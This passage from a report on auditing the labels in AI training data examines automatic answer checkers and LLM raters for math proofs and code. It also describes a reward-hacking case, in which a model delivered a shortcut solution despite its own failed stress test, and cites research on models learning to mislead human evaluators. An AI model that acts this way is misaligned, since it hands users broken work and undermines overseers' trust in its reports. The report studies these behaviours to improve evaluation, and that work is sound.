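3. Otherwise it parses both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other, and has an algebra library such as SymPy simplify the result. If the difference simplifies to zero, the answers are equal.
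4. Some checkers also convert both answers to decimals and accept a small difference.

A checker that stops after comparing the text will reject equivalent forms. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give the example of 1/√2 and √2/2, which are the same number. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, so the symbolic comparison accepts the pair. These invented examples show what can still go wrong:

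| Reference | Response | Text comparison | Symbolic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| √2/2 | 1/√2 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 12 | 12 cm | Rejects | Rejects, unless the clean-up removes units |
| {1, 2} | x = 2 or x = 1 | Rejects | Rejects, unless it has a rule for lists |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | Rejects | Rejects, unless it allows rounding |
| 100 | 97 | Rejects | Accepts, if it allows a 5% difference |

The algebra library can also fail to simplify a difference to zero when the two expressions are equal. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can determine, for every expression built from functions such as the sine and the exponential, whether it equals zero.

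The last row of the table shows a false acceptance. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) accepts numerical answers within 5% of the reference. This tolerance is reasonable for a measured quantity in physics, but it would accept a wrong answer to a counting problem.

False rejections are especially harmful in preference data, because a pair built by comparing final answers can have a correct solution labeled as rejected. An auditor can find these cases cheaply by giving an LLM rater only the checker's rejections, along with the reference answer. Comparing two short answers is easy even for a small model. Sheng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this comparison, and its verdicts matched the human labels on all of their development examples.

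Some proof problems can be rewritten to have an answer that a program can check. Instead of asking for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for positive numbers, Sheng and colleagues ask for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds. The answer is 2. They also ask which relation holds between two expressions, with six options. Always choosing the most frequent option gets 26% of those questions right, so a right answer is weak evidence of a proof.

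### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer by guessing or by generalising from a few examples. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions to 146 competition problems with known answers. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by rewarding right final answers. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the readers found the reasoning sound in only 58 solutions (39.7%). About half of the right answers had a flawed argument. The models got the right answer on 13 of the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of those 13 solutions had a sound argument.

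Flawed solutions also get into training data. Guo and colleagues took 56 of the problems from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset that developers use for finetuning, and write that 57.7% of the solutions were flawed. Their table gives 57.7% as the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning. By that table, 26 of the 56 solutions (46%) were flawed.

A solution that reaches the correct final answer through flawed reasoning is rightly labeled correct if the dataset's criterion is the final answer. But a checker that tests only the final answer can't supply labels for a dataset meant to teach sound reasoning.

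It can also be hard to say what counts as a sound solution. Ren and colleagues looked for solutions that reach the right answer through a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or searching for a number that fits. Their panel of LLM raters judged that the share of right answers reached this way ranged from 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1) across eleven models. In one of their examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root to estimate the size of the primes, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched.

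Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. The answer is still fully justified. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so any six primes with that product must be the right ones. Designers of a number theory benchmark might want to exclude this solution, but a dataset that rewards correct solutions should accept it.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. On solutions that experts had labeled, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. If those error rates hold elsewhere, Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the true shares must be higher than the reported ones is correct only where shortcuts make up more than about 30% of solutions. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses and the reported share is too high.

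### Checking every step

If a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument, a rater has to check the argument step by step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 80 recent problems from ten mathematics olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 responses, and found 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect.

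The labels count a step as correct only if it is true, is properly justified and does not build on an earlier error. The rater's prompt has to state this rule, because school examiners often give credit for correct work after a slip. The benchmark's prompt, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints, marks the rule as important and explains it twice.

Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, so a rater that passes every step gets only 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5% and GPT-4.1 only 56.2%. The paper's second score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies that balanced accuracy averages, and together the two scores reveal how GPT-4.1 failed. Let $p$ be the accuracy on correct steps, $q$ the accuracy on incorrect ones, $b$ the balanced accuracy and $f$ the balanced F1. Then

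$$b = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad f = \frac{2pq}{p+q}, \qquad \text{so} \quad p + q = 2b \quad \text{and} \quad pq = bf$$

For GPT-4.1, $b$ is 0.562 and $f$ is 0.247, which gives accuracies of about 98% on correct steps and 14% on incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the weaker raters, which pass nearly every step. GPT-5's two accuracies are much closer together, at about 94% and 79%.

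A rater's accuracy also depends on how the auditor runs it. To find the first error in a solution, the auditor can ask for it directly or ask for a verdict on every step and take the first failure. Asking for every verdict raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 on this task from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6, so the choice needs testing for each rater. Longer reasoning helped consistently. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on the step verdicts when it reasoned at length. For the smaller gpt-oss model, taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick attempts made almost no difference.

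### What newer raters have changed

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh et al., August 2026) ran newer models on Hard2Verify. It mostly used its own prompt, which asks for a list of defects instead of a verdict on every step.

| Rater | Prompt | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Pandit and colleagues) | Verdict on every step | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Verdict on every step | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | List of defects | 83.9 |
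| Claude Opus 4.6 | List of defects | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | List of defects | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | List of defects | 69.5 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b, after discussion | List of defects | 82.3 |

GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5 with the same prompt. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it found only 62.5% of the incorrect ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the 83.1 that Pandit and colleagues had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the prompt may explain much of that. The prompt tells the rater to leave out any defect it can't describe specifically, so the rater could omit real ones. Wang, Singh and colleagues ran only GPT-5.4 with both prompts, so their results can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model for Gemini. The tests also cover only models released by mid-2026, and later ones may do better.

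The most useful method for someone on a budget is a discussion among three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy lists defects independently, then they argue until they agree or stop making progress. This raised the score by 13 points over the best single copy and cost about $12 for the 200 solutions, against $79 for a single pass with Opus 4.6. A majority vote among the raters did much worse, catching only 38% to 63% of the incorrect steps, because raters seldom flag exactly the same step. Flagging every step that any rater had flagged gave most of the benefit without a discussion. This fits AICET's advice to fail an output if it gets a few votes against it.

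### Grading a whole proof

LLM raters can accept flawed proofs even when they only have to judge the proof as a whole, which seems easier because one fatal error is enough to reject it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, November 2025) reports a small test of this. The team collected 24 proofs written by a gpt-oss model for each of two hard problems, 5 and 6, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs contained critical errors, but GPT-5, reasoning at length, accepted 7 of them as correct.

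That is an accuracy of 41 in 48, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), and a false acceptance rate of 14.6%. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed the problem. The 48 proofs cover just two problems, and with so few proofs the true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 28%. Another rater had also filtered many of the proofs, which may have favoured the more convincing failures, but an auditor who filters generated proofs faces the same selection.

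A false acceptance rate of 14.6% may sound tolerable. Suppose, though, that a rater with this rate accepts 90% of correct proofs, and that 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct. It accepts 45 of the 50 correct proofs and 139 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 184 accepted proofs are correct, or about a quarter. The share depends heavily on how many proofs were correct to begin with:

| Correct proofs in 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
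|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 139 | 24% |
| 200 | 180 | 117 | 61% |
| 500 | 450 | 73 | 86% |

The rejections are far more trustworthy. In the first row, only 5 of the 816 proofs the rater rejects are correct. A second pass over the accepted proofs would raise the correct share from 24% to 67% if its errors were independent of those in the first pass. But the failed majority vote suggests that GPT-5 tends to repeat its mistakes.

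Mahdavi and colleagues found the same effect in a larger set of 204 olympiad proofs, few of which were correct. With a general prompt, a Qwen3 model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter prompt raised that share to 58%, and the model still accepted 87% of the correct proofs.

Surprisingly, the reference solution didn't help, although references helped so much with short answers. A proof can take a different route from the reference, and then the rater still has to check the argument itself. References do seem to help weaker raters. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested raters without a reference and found small open models up to about 10 points behind the best. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that this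 gap closes entirely on pass/fail grading when the rater has a reference. A weaker rater that matches a strong one is still not safe on hard problems, because the strong rater fails there too.

The best rater in the tests by Naik and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 87.7% on three sets of competition proofs. Awarding partial credit remains harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and had 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.76, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so this result is better evidence of how well models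 grade to a marking scheme than of how well they find the mistakes that models really make.

An auditor who tests a proof rater also has to check that a rater can't score well on the test without judging the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that uses no mathematics and applied it to a public set of labeled proofs. It fails a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it passes only proofs that contain a line of three dashes. This rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes. A fairer test would include both correct and incorrect proofs from every model and for every kind of problem.

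### Errors passed over and errors invented

Raters hallucinate in both directions. They accept steps that aren't there, and they report faults that don't exist.

Pandit and colleagues describe two faulty steps that Seed-OSS-36B, used as a rater, passed as correct. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two polynomials were equal everywhere after showing it only at a single point. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Naik and colleagues found two ways raters miss such errors. Sometimes the rater repeats the faulty argument and accepts it. At other times it identifies a missing justification, supplies one, and passes the proof as if the proof had included it.

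One of their prompts makes use of this habit by telling the rater to repair the proof and to fail it if the repair is more than trivial. Together with eleven others, it led gpt-oss-120b to identify almost all of 140 known errors. But with only one such prompt, a rater rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore use twelve runs, spread over eight different prompts, and accept a proof if it passes at least eight of the runs. On one set of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating one prompt five times hadn't helped GPT-5, so the variety of prompts probably matters more than the number of votes.

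In *LemmaBench* (2026), a test on research-level lemmas, strict raters tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would consider insignificant.

In *Beyond Gold Standards* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 found a genuine error but garbled its report, so the error looks invented. It was comparing a question with its translation into a formal language. The question has x² + 9 and the translation has x² + 5, but GPT-4.1 reported that the translation had x² + 5 "instead of" x² + 5. The human expert saw the same error, and disagreed with GPT-4.1 only about whether a wrong constant counts as a failure of logic.

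GPT-4.1 did invent a flaw in one example in the same appendix. The question asks how many non-equilateral triangles with a perimeter of 60 have whole-number sides in arithmetic sequence, and the answer is 9. The translation includes the condition that any two sides must together be longer than the third. GPT-4.1 called this condition redundant because the sides already increase in equal steps, but lengths of 10, 20 and 30 also do so and can't form a triangle. Without the condition, the count would be 20.

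GPT-4.1 still passed the translation, and its verdict is defensible. The expert failed the translation for excluding isosceles triangles as well as equilateral ones, but the extra exclusion makes no difference when all three sides already have different lengths. A sound verdict can come with a false reason, so an auditor who uses the rater's reasons to correct a dataset has to check them separately from the verdicts.

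The prompt in *Reasoning Jury* requires a quotation from the solution as evidence for every defect. A script can then check that the quoted words appear in the solution, which would catch some garbled reports, but it can't check whether the quoted step is wrong.

### Splitting the job among specialised raters

Instead of asking one rater whether a solution is sound, an auditor can ask several raters about one kind of fault each. Sheng and colleagues did this for inequality problems. They used one rater for the final answer and four for faults that they had often seen in models' solutions, and a solution had to pass all five. They compared the verdicts with human labels on a development set:

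| Rater | What it looks for | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | An answer equivalent to the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toy case | A general claim supported only by examples, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Logical gap | A missing or unjustified step | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Approximation | Rounding that affects the argument, such as 1.414 for √2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Computation | Wrong arithmetic | 0.71 | 0.80 |

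The five raters had an average F1 of 0.93, while a single rater that had to consider everything at once agreed poorly with people. The computation rater was the weakest of the five, possibly because a language model has to pick out the arithmetic and translate it correctly into Python code. The calculation itself should be reliable, since the rater runs that code.

With these raters, Grok 3 mini's score on the benchmark fell from 71.5% for right answers alone to 6.0% for solutions that were also sound. The most common fault was a logical gap, which appeared in 85% of a model's solutions on average. False alarms may account for part of the drop. If each of the four fault raters wrongly failed 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of sound solutions would fail at least one rater. Sheng and colleagues also chose the models for their raters partly by performance on the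 development set, which was small.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when raters compared formal translations with the original questions. They replaced one overall question with nine narrow ones, such as whether all the constants are right. In 17 of 20 comparisons, raters using the narrow questions agreed best with people on which of two translations was better.

Dividing the work by step instead of by kind of fault has produced mixed results. Mahdavi and colleagues judged every step separately and passed a proof only if all its steps passed. The accepted proofs were more often correct, but the raters rejected so many correct ones that overall accuracy fell. Guo and colleagues report that the same approach raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 for finding flawed solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. False alarms lowered this score only a little, because most of the solutions in their data were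 flawed. On the 146 problems with known answers, a rater that failed every solution would have an F1 of about 75%.

### What a formal proof checker settles

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle removes the need to judge the argument. Someone writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, and an unmarked gap makes the check fail. An auditor should still search the file for "sorry", which in Lean stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning, and for any axioms the author has added.

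Most responses in an alignment dataset are in natural language, so they need to be translated into a formal language before a proof assistant can check them. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, most proofs will probably be graded in natural language until formal tools cover all of research mathematics.

Even after a successful check, someone must judge whether the formal statement matches the question. The question that was translated with the wrong constant defines f(x) as x² + 9 when x is below −5 and as 3x − 8 otherwise, and asks for the sum of all x with f(x) = 10. The answer is 6, because 3x − 8 equals 10 when x is 6, and x² + 9 is never 10 when x is below −5. The translation has x² + 5 instead of x² + 9, but the answer is still 6, so the mistranslated statement is true and a proof assistant would accept a valid proof of it.

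People make such mistakes too. In miniF2F, a widely used set of formal problems, one question asks for the smallest value of an expression. The human-written Isabelle version states only that the expression is never below 12, and leaves out that it reaches 12. In ProofNet, another set, a human-written statement is missing a minus sign, which makes it false and impossible to prove.

LLM raters can miss mismatches between a formal statement and the question it translates. GPT-4.1 described one translation as accurate although it adds up n + 1 terms where the question has n. Human judgment is also unreliable. When two people ranked three formal versions of each statement, their rankings matched for 38% of the miniF2F problems and 22% of the harder ProofNet ones. An auditor should compare the formal statement with the question, one condition and one constant at a time, before counting a formally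 checked response as correct.

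## Rating code

Unlike a proof in English, a program can be run, so an auditor can label it without relying on anyone's opinion. The usual tool is a unit test, which calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected output. Datasets built this way count a solution as correct if it passes every test in a suite and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of these labels depends on the tests, and some records, such as the text-scrambling program from HelpSteer3, have none. For those, a rater has to judge the code by reading it or write its own tests.

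### What running a program shows

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes the negative numbers from a list, and a model answers with this invented program:

```python
def remove_negatives(numbers):
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            numbers.remove(n)
    return numbers
```

| Input | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| [3, −1, 4] | [3, 4] | [3, 4] |
| [−5, 2, −7] | [2] | [2] |
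| [] | [] | [] |
| [−1, −2, 3] | [3] | [−2, 3] |

The program would count as correct without the fourth test, which it fails. The code reads like a plain translation of the request, and a rater can see the fault by reading only if they know that Python steps through a list by position. When the loop removes −1 from the first position, −2 moves into that position, but the loop moves on to the second and skips −2. The rater also has to think of a list with two negative numbers in a row, because the function returns the right result for every other list.

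Testing with random inputs finds this fault quickly. In a list of five numbers, 19 of the 32 possible arrangements of negatives and non-negatives have two negatives side by side. If each number is equally likely to be either, one random list reveals the fault 59% of the time, and three lists reveal it 93% of the time. Nobody has to write expected outputs, because a script can check whether any negative number is left.

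Other faults hardly ever show up on random inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe a task to write a fast function that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector. One solution used a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that fails when the entries differ enormously in size, because rounding wipes out a small difference the shortcut relies on. The benchmark checked the solution on one random matrix of each size, and its speed test ran 100 more per size but discarded the results. More matrices of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since the model that wrote the solution had tried 500 per size without a failure. Sun and colleagues' verifier found a failing matrix, with entries around −5.4 × 10²³, after trying 4,083.

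They call the solution reward hacking. Their best evidence is that the model delivered the shortcut even though its own later stress test had shown a failure on a 2×2 matrix. The program is wrong under the condition stated in the task, although few users would ever encounter such a matrix.

Tests don't measure whether code is readable or has enough comments, both of which the HelpSteer3 annotators had to judge. Ordinary tests also miss many security faults. For example, a function that pastes a user's text straight into a database command works on ordinary input, but a user can enter text that the database runs as a command. If the request is unclear, whoever writes the test decides what it means. In the text-scrambling task, the expected output depends on how the test writer understood "first letter".

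Tests can also be broken. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, checked the 460 problems in CoderEval, a set of Java and Python programming tasks with tests. In 59 problems, the benchmark's reference solution failed. In another 27, the tests passed a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, dropped 45 of 267 tasks from published benchmarks because the checking was faulty. In 35 of these, the script counted skipped tests as passes. An auditor can catch many such faults by running a correct solution and a do-nothing solution through every test suite before using its labels.

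### Raters that only read the code

Crupi and colleagues used the remaining 374 problems to find out how well language models judge correctness without running anything. The raters were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and six open code models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Each rater received a description and a function, without a reference solution, and judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. People had written some of the functions, and the same eight models had written the rest. The test results served as the correct labels. GPT-4 Turbo did best overall:

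| GPT-4 Turbo | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs rejected | 28% | 54% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 50% | 35% |
| Cohen's kappa with the test results | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The researchers then read a random sample of each rater's mistakes. Of the wrong programs that raters had accepted, 37% contained a bug the rater had overlooked. In 32% the rater couldn't see other code that the function depended on, and in 27% the description was unclear. More context might fix the second problem and a clearer description the third, but more careful reading would not fix either.

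In a further test, they took 332 correct programs that both GPT models had accepted and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained a small bug, and the other behaved exactly like the original but had a change such as a renamed variable or a different kind of loop. GPT-4 Turbo rejected at least 88% of the buggy copies, so it wasn't just guessing. But it also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. An auditor can run the same test on any rater. If renaming a variable changes the rater's verdict, that verdict shouldn't count against a label.

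The catch rate for injected bugs was high, but GPT-4 Turbo had accepted 50% of wrong Java programs. Injected bugs may be easier to spot than the mistakes models make, and the rater had already judged these programs correctly. A rater's score on injected bugs therefore probably overstates how well it would do on a real dataset.

Crupi and colleagues also conclude that raters underrate code written by people. Their comparison exaggerates the effect, because all the human-written functions had passed their tests, so raters could err only by underrating them. In a fairer comparison, limited to correct programs, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, against 28% of all Java functions. The gap may be partly due to difficulty, since the models that wrote code probably solved mostly the easier problems.

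GPT-4 Turbo was much better at rating summaries, the short descriptions that tell a programmer what a function does. Nine people scored 1,163 summaries from 1 to 5, with three people scoring each summary. On whether a summary covers the content of the code, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the median human score was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 among the people. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. On conciseness and ease of reading, the model's agreement was only 0.29 to 0.44.

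Crupi and colleagues suggest that the model did better on summaries because it had seen so much text in training. Judging summaries also takes less precision. A rater with a rough understanding of the code can tell a good summary from a poor one, but whether a program is correct can depend on a single character. The agreement figures aren't directly comparable, because the summary ratings were checked against people's opinions and the correctness ratings against test results.

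Models that reason at length before answering have improved on these results. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 raters on 5,352 pairs of responses to tasks based on competition problems. In each pair, one response passes all the tests and the other fails. The tasks are writing a program, repairing a faulty one, and predicting the expected output for a test. Raters saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

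| Rater | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The first four raters reason at length, unlike the last two. Self-Taught-70B was trained specifically as a rater, yet the far smaller Qwen3-8B beats it. Swapping the order of the responses changed some raters' accuracy by up to 14 points, and *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts on code also depend on the task format and prompt wording.

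Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. The twelve raters averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's mistakes may be subtler, or the problems it sometimes fails may be harder. Either way, an auditor should test a rater on code from the models that wrote the dataset.

Jiang and colleagues recommend comparing two programs over scoring each from 1 to 5, because about half of the pairs tied when scored separately. QwQ-32B gave the better program the higher score in 46.1% of pairs and the lower score in 7.3%, and the rest were ties. Breaking the ties by coin toss would give 69.4% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for direct comparison, so comparison is better if the rater has to pick a winner. But an auditor doesn't always need a winner. When the two scores differed, QwQ-32B was right 86% of the time, and the ties show which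 pairs need testing.

Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, rate attempts at command-line tasks, first by reading the written record and separately by running its own checks on the finished work. Each task had five recorded attempts, and in 36 tasks some attempts had passed and others had failed. The model ranked a passing attempt first in 24 of these 36 tasks when it read the record and in 30 when it ran checks. The scoring rule favours running checks, because that method has only a few possible verdicts and so produces more ties, and a tie for first place counts as a success if any of the tied attempts passed. Running checks probably helps, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

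### Raters that write their own tests

If a dataset has no tests, a model can write them. Yin and colleagues measured how well 19 models do this. Each received a task and wrote a verifier, a program that returns pass or fail for any proposed solution. The researchers then ran the verifiers on valid and invalid solutions that the models had not seen. In the 47 code tasks, the solutions were changes to real software projects such as Django and Matplotlib.

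| Model that wrote the verifiers | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The verifiers seem too strict mainly because some of them reject every solution. In an additional set of runs on all 222 tasks in the benchmark, between 68 and 75 of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers did this. They caused more than 93% of the false rejections and also got a perfect score on invalid solutions. By the published averages, the remaining verifiers accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected 89% to 92% of invalid ones, so they were more likely to accept an invalid solution than to reject a valid one. An auditor can find the broken verifiers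 by testing each one on a solution known to be valid.

One of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers for a Django bug rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. Nothing in the task forbids such a change, and all four valid solutions in the benchmark made one. The model had tested its verifier, but with a solution that changed a different file, so the test passed. Two of its verifiers for a Matplotlib bug similarly rejected any change to the folder that contains the code for 3D plots, and so rejected all the valid solutions.

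Developers who use such verifiers to select training data lose a whole task when its verifier rejects everything, and lose unusual valid solutions when the verifier works but accepts too narrow a range of solutions. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers accepted 69% of the reference solutions but only 57% of the alternative ones, which solved the task differently. The eleven best models all showed a gap in this direction, although the two kinds of solution may cover a somewhat different mix of tasks.

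Repeated filtering makes unusual correct solutions even rarer. Suppose 20 of 100 correct solutions are unusual, and a verifier accepts 95% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the unusual ones. It keeps 76 ordinary and 8 unusual solutions, so the unusual share falls from 20% to 9.5%. If a model trained on these solutions generates new ones in the same proportions, and the same verifier filters them, the share falls to about 4%.

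Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary test suites. Models that were good at judging whether a program was correct (F1 of 0.74 to 0.90) wrote suites that passed only 19% to 42% of correct programs, often because the suites tested for requirements the task never stated. The models wrote these suites in one go, without step-by-step reasoning. Letting them reason first narrowed the gap between judging programs and writing tests for Claude Opus but not for GPT-5.1.

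Discarding every test suite that failed a known-correct program cut false rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, but left only 5–39% of the suites. Many of the others could be repaired because the models had mostly chosen good inputs and then miscalculated the outputs. The researchers ran a correct program on those inputs and replaced the wrong expected outputs with its results. This gave 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still caught at least 94% of wrong programs.

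Models are also poor at noticing these miscalculations. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models judge test cases for 200 competition problems. When a model judged its own test cases, most of its mistakes were wrong cases that it accepted as correct. QwQ-32B judged up to 90% of the official cases correctly, but this is weak evidence of skill because all the official cases are correct, so a rater that accepts everything would score 100%.

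The same study ran models' programs on tests the models had written themselves. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its programs' pass rate was up to 40 points higher than on the official tests. When a correct program supplied the expected outputs, the difference was at most 5 points. A program that passes tests written by the same model may therefore contain the same mistakes as the tests.

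### Invented bugs

A rater that reads code can also report bugs that aren't there. Crupi and colleagues found this to be the most common reason for rejecting a correct program. It accounted for 33% of the false rejections they examined, in which the rater criticised statements that weren't in the function or said something was missing when it was there. People make this mistake too. For example, one HelpSteer3 annotator complained that a program lacked a check it contained.

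OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is an early example of a model trained to write critiques of code. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI trained it to detect bugs using reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that could assess how serious a bug was. Such training has to penalise false reports as well as reward true ones, or the critic will learn to report too much.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how accurately an LLM rates code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a correct and a buggy program for each of over 700 tasks. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked the model to explain any fault and fix it. The models often rejected correct programs, and the more detailed prompts led to more misjudgments.

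Both of the longer prompts asked for the verdict first, so this result doesn't contradict the advice to put the explanation before the verdict. The extra misjudgments probably occurred because asking for a fix suggests to the model that something is broken. An auditor can still ask the model to reason first about what the program does and whether that meets the request, but should leave any repair for a later prompt.

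Jin and Chen use the proposed fixes to check whether reported bugs are real. Their filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the same tests, including extra tests derived from the task description. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the rater probably invented the bug. Reviewers can also ask a rater for an input on which the program fails, and running the program on that input settles most claims about wrong behaviour. For `remove_negatives`, the list [−1, −2, 3] would prove the bug.

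### Run, test, read, then ask a person

An auditor checking a preference pair of two programs can combine these methods in the following order to rely on judgment as little as possible.

1. **Run both programs** in an isolated environment. Log crashes, timeouts and missing libraries separately from wrong outputs, because a program that fails for lack of a library may be correct.
2. **Test them.** If the dataset has tests, first confirm that a correct solution passes and a do-nothing solution fails. If it has none, have a model suggest inputs, including extreme ones, and run both programs on them. Where the outputs differ and the request allows only one answer, at least one program is wrong, and someone has to work out the right output only for those inputs. Matching outputs are weaker evidence, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that programs written by models tend to fail the same tests.
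3. **Have a rater read the code** for what the tests can't show, such as security faults, readability and requirements that no test covers. Ask for a failing input with every bug it reports, and run it.
4. **Ask a person** about the pairs where the label still conflicts with the evidence, and about unclear requests. The person should see the test results and the disputed input, and should decide what the request meant before deciding which program is better.

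## Tasks that people cannot judge reliably either

If running and testing two programs doesn't show which is better, the auditor asks a person, but on hard tasks that person may not know either.

Sometimes the reader lacks the expertise to judge an item. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIRD, a public set of questions paired with database queries. The question asks for the account numbers of the oldest female clients with the lowest average salary. The query ends with a command to return only one row, although several accounts qualify. A reader who doesn't know SQL, the language of the query, is unlikely to notice the error.

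Experts can run out of time, especially on long responses. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a text that takes about 15 minutes to read. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers compared pairs of legal documents. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. Those extra words alone take over two minutes to read, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, so many of the lawyers probably didn't read both documents in full.

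Readers who can't check the substance of an answer may judge it by superficial features instead. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. People also tend to answer even when they have no opinion. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These verdicts depended on people who contradicted themselves, though the result doesn't show which verdicts were right.

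### What agreement between people shows

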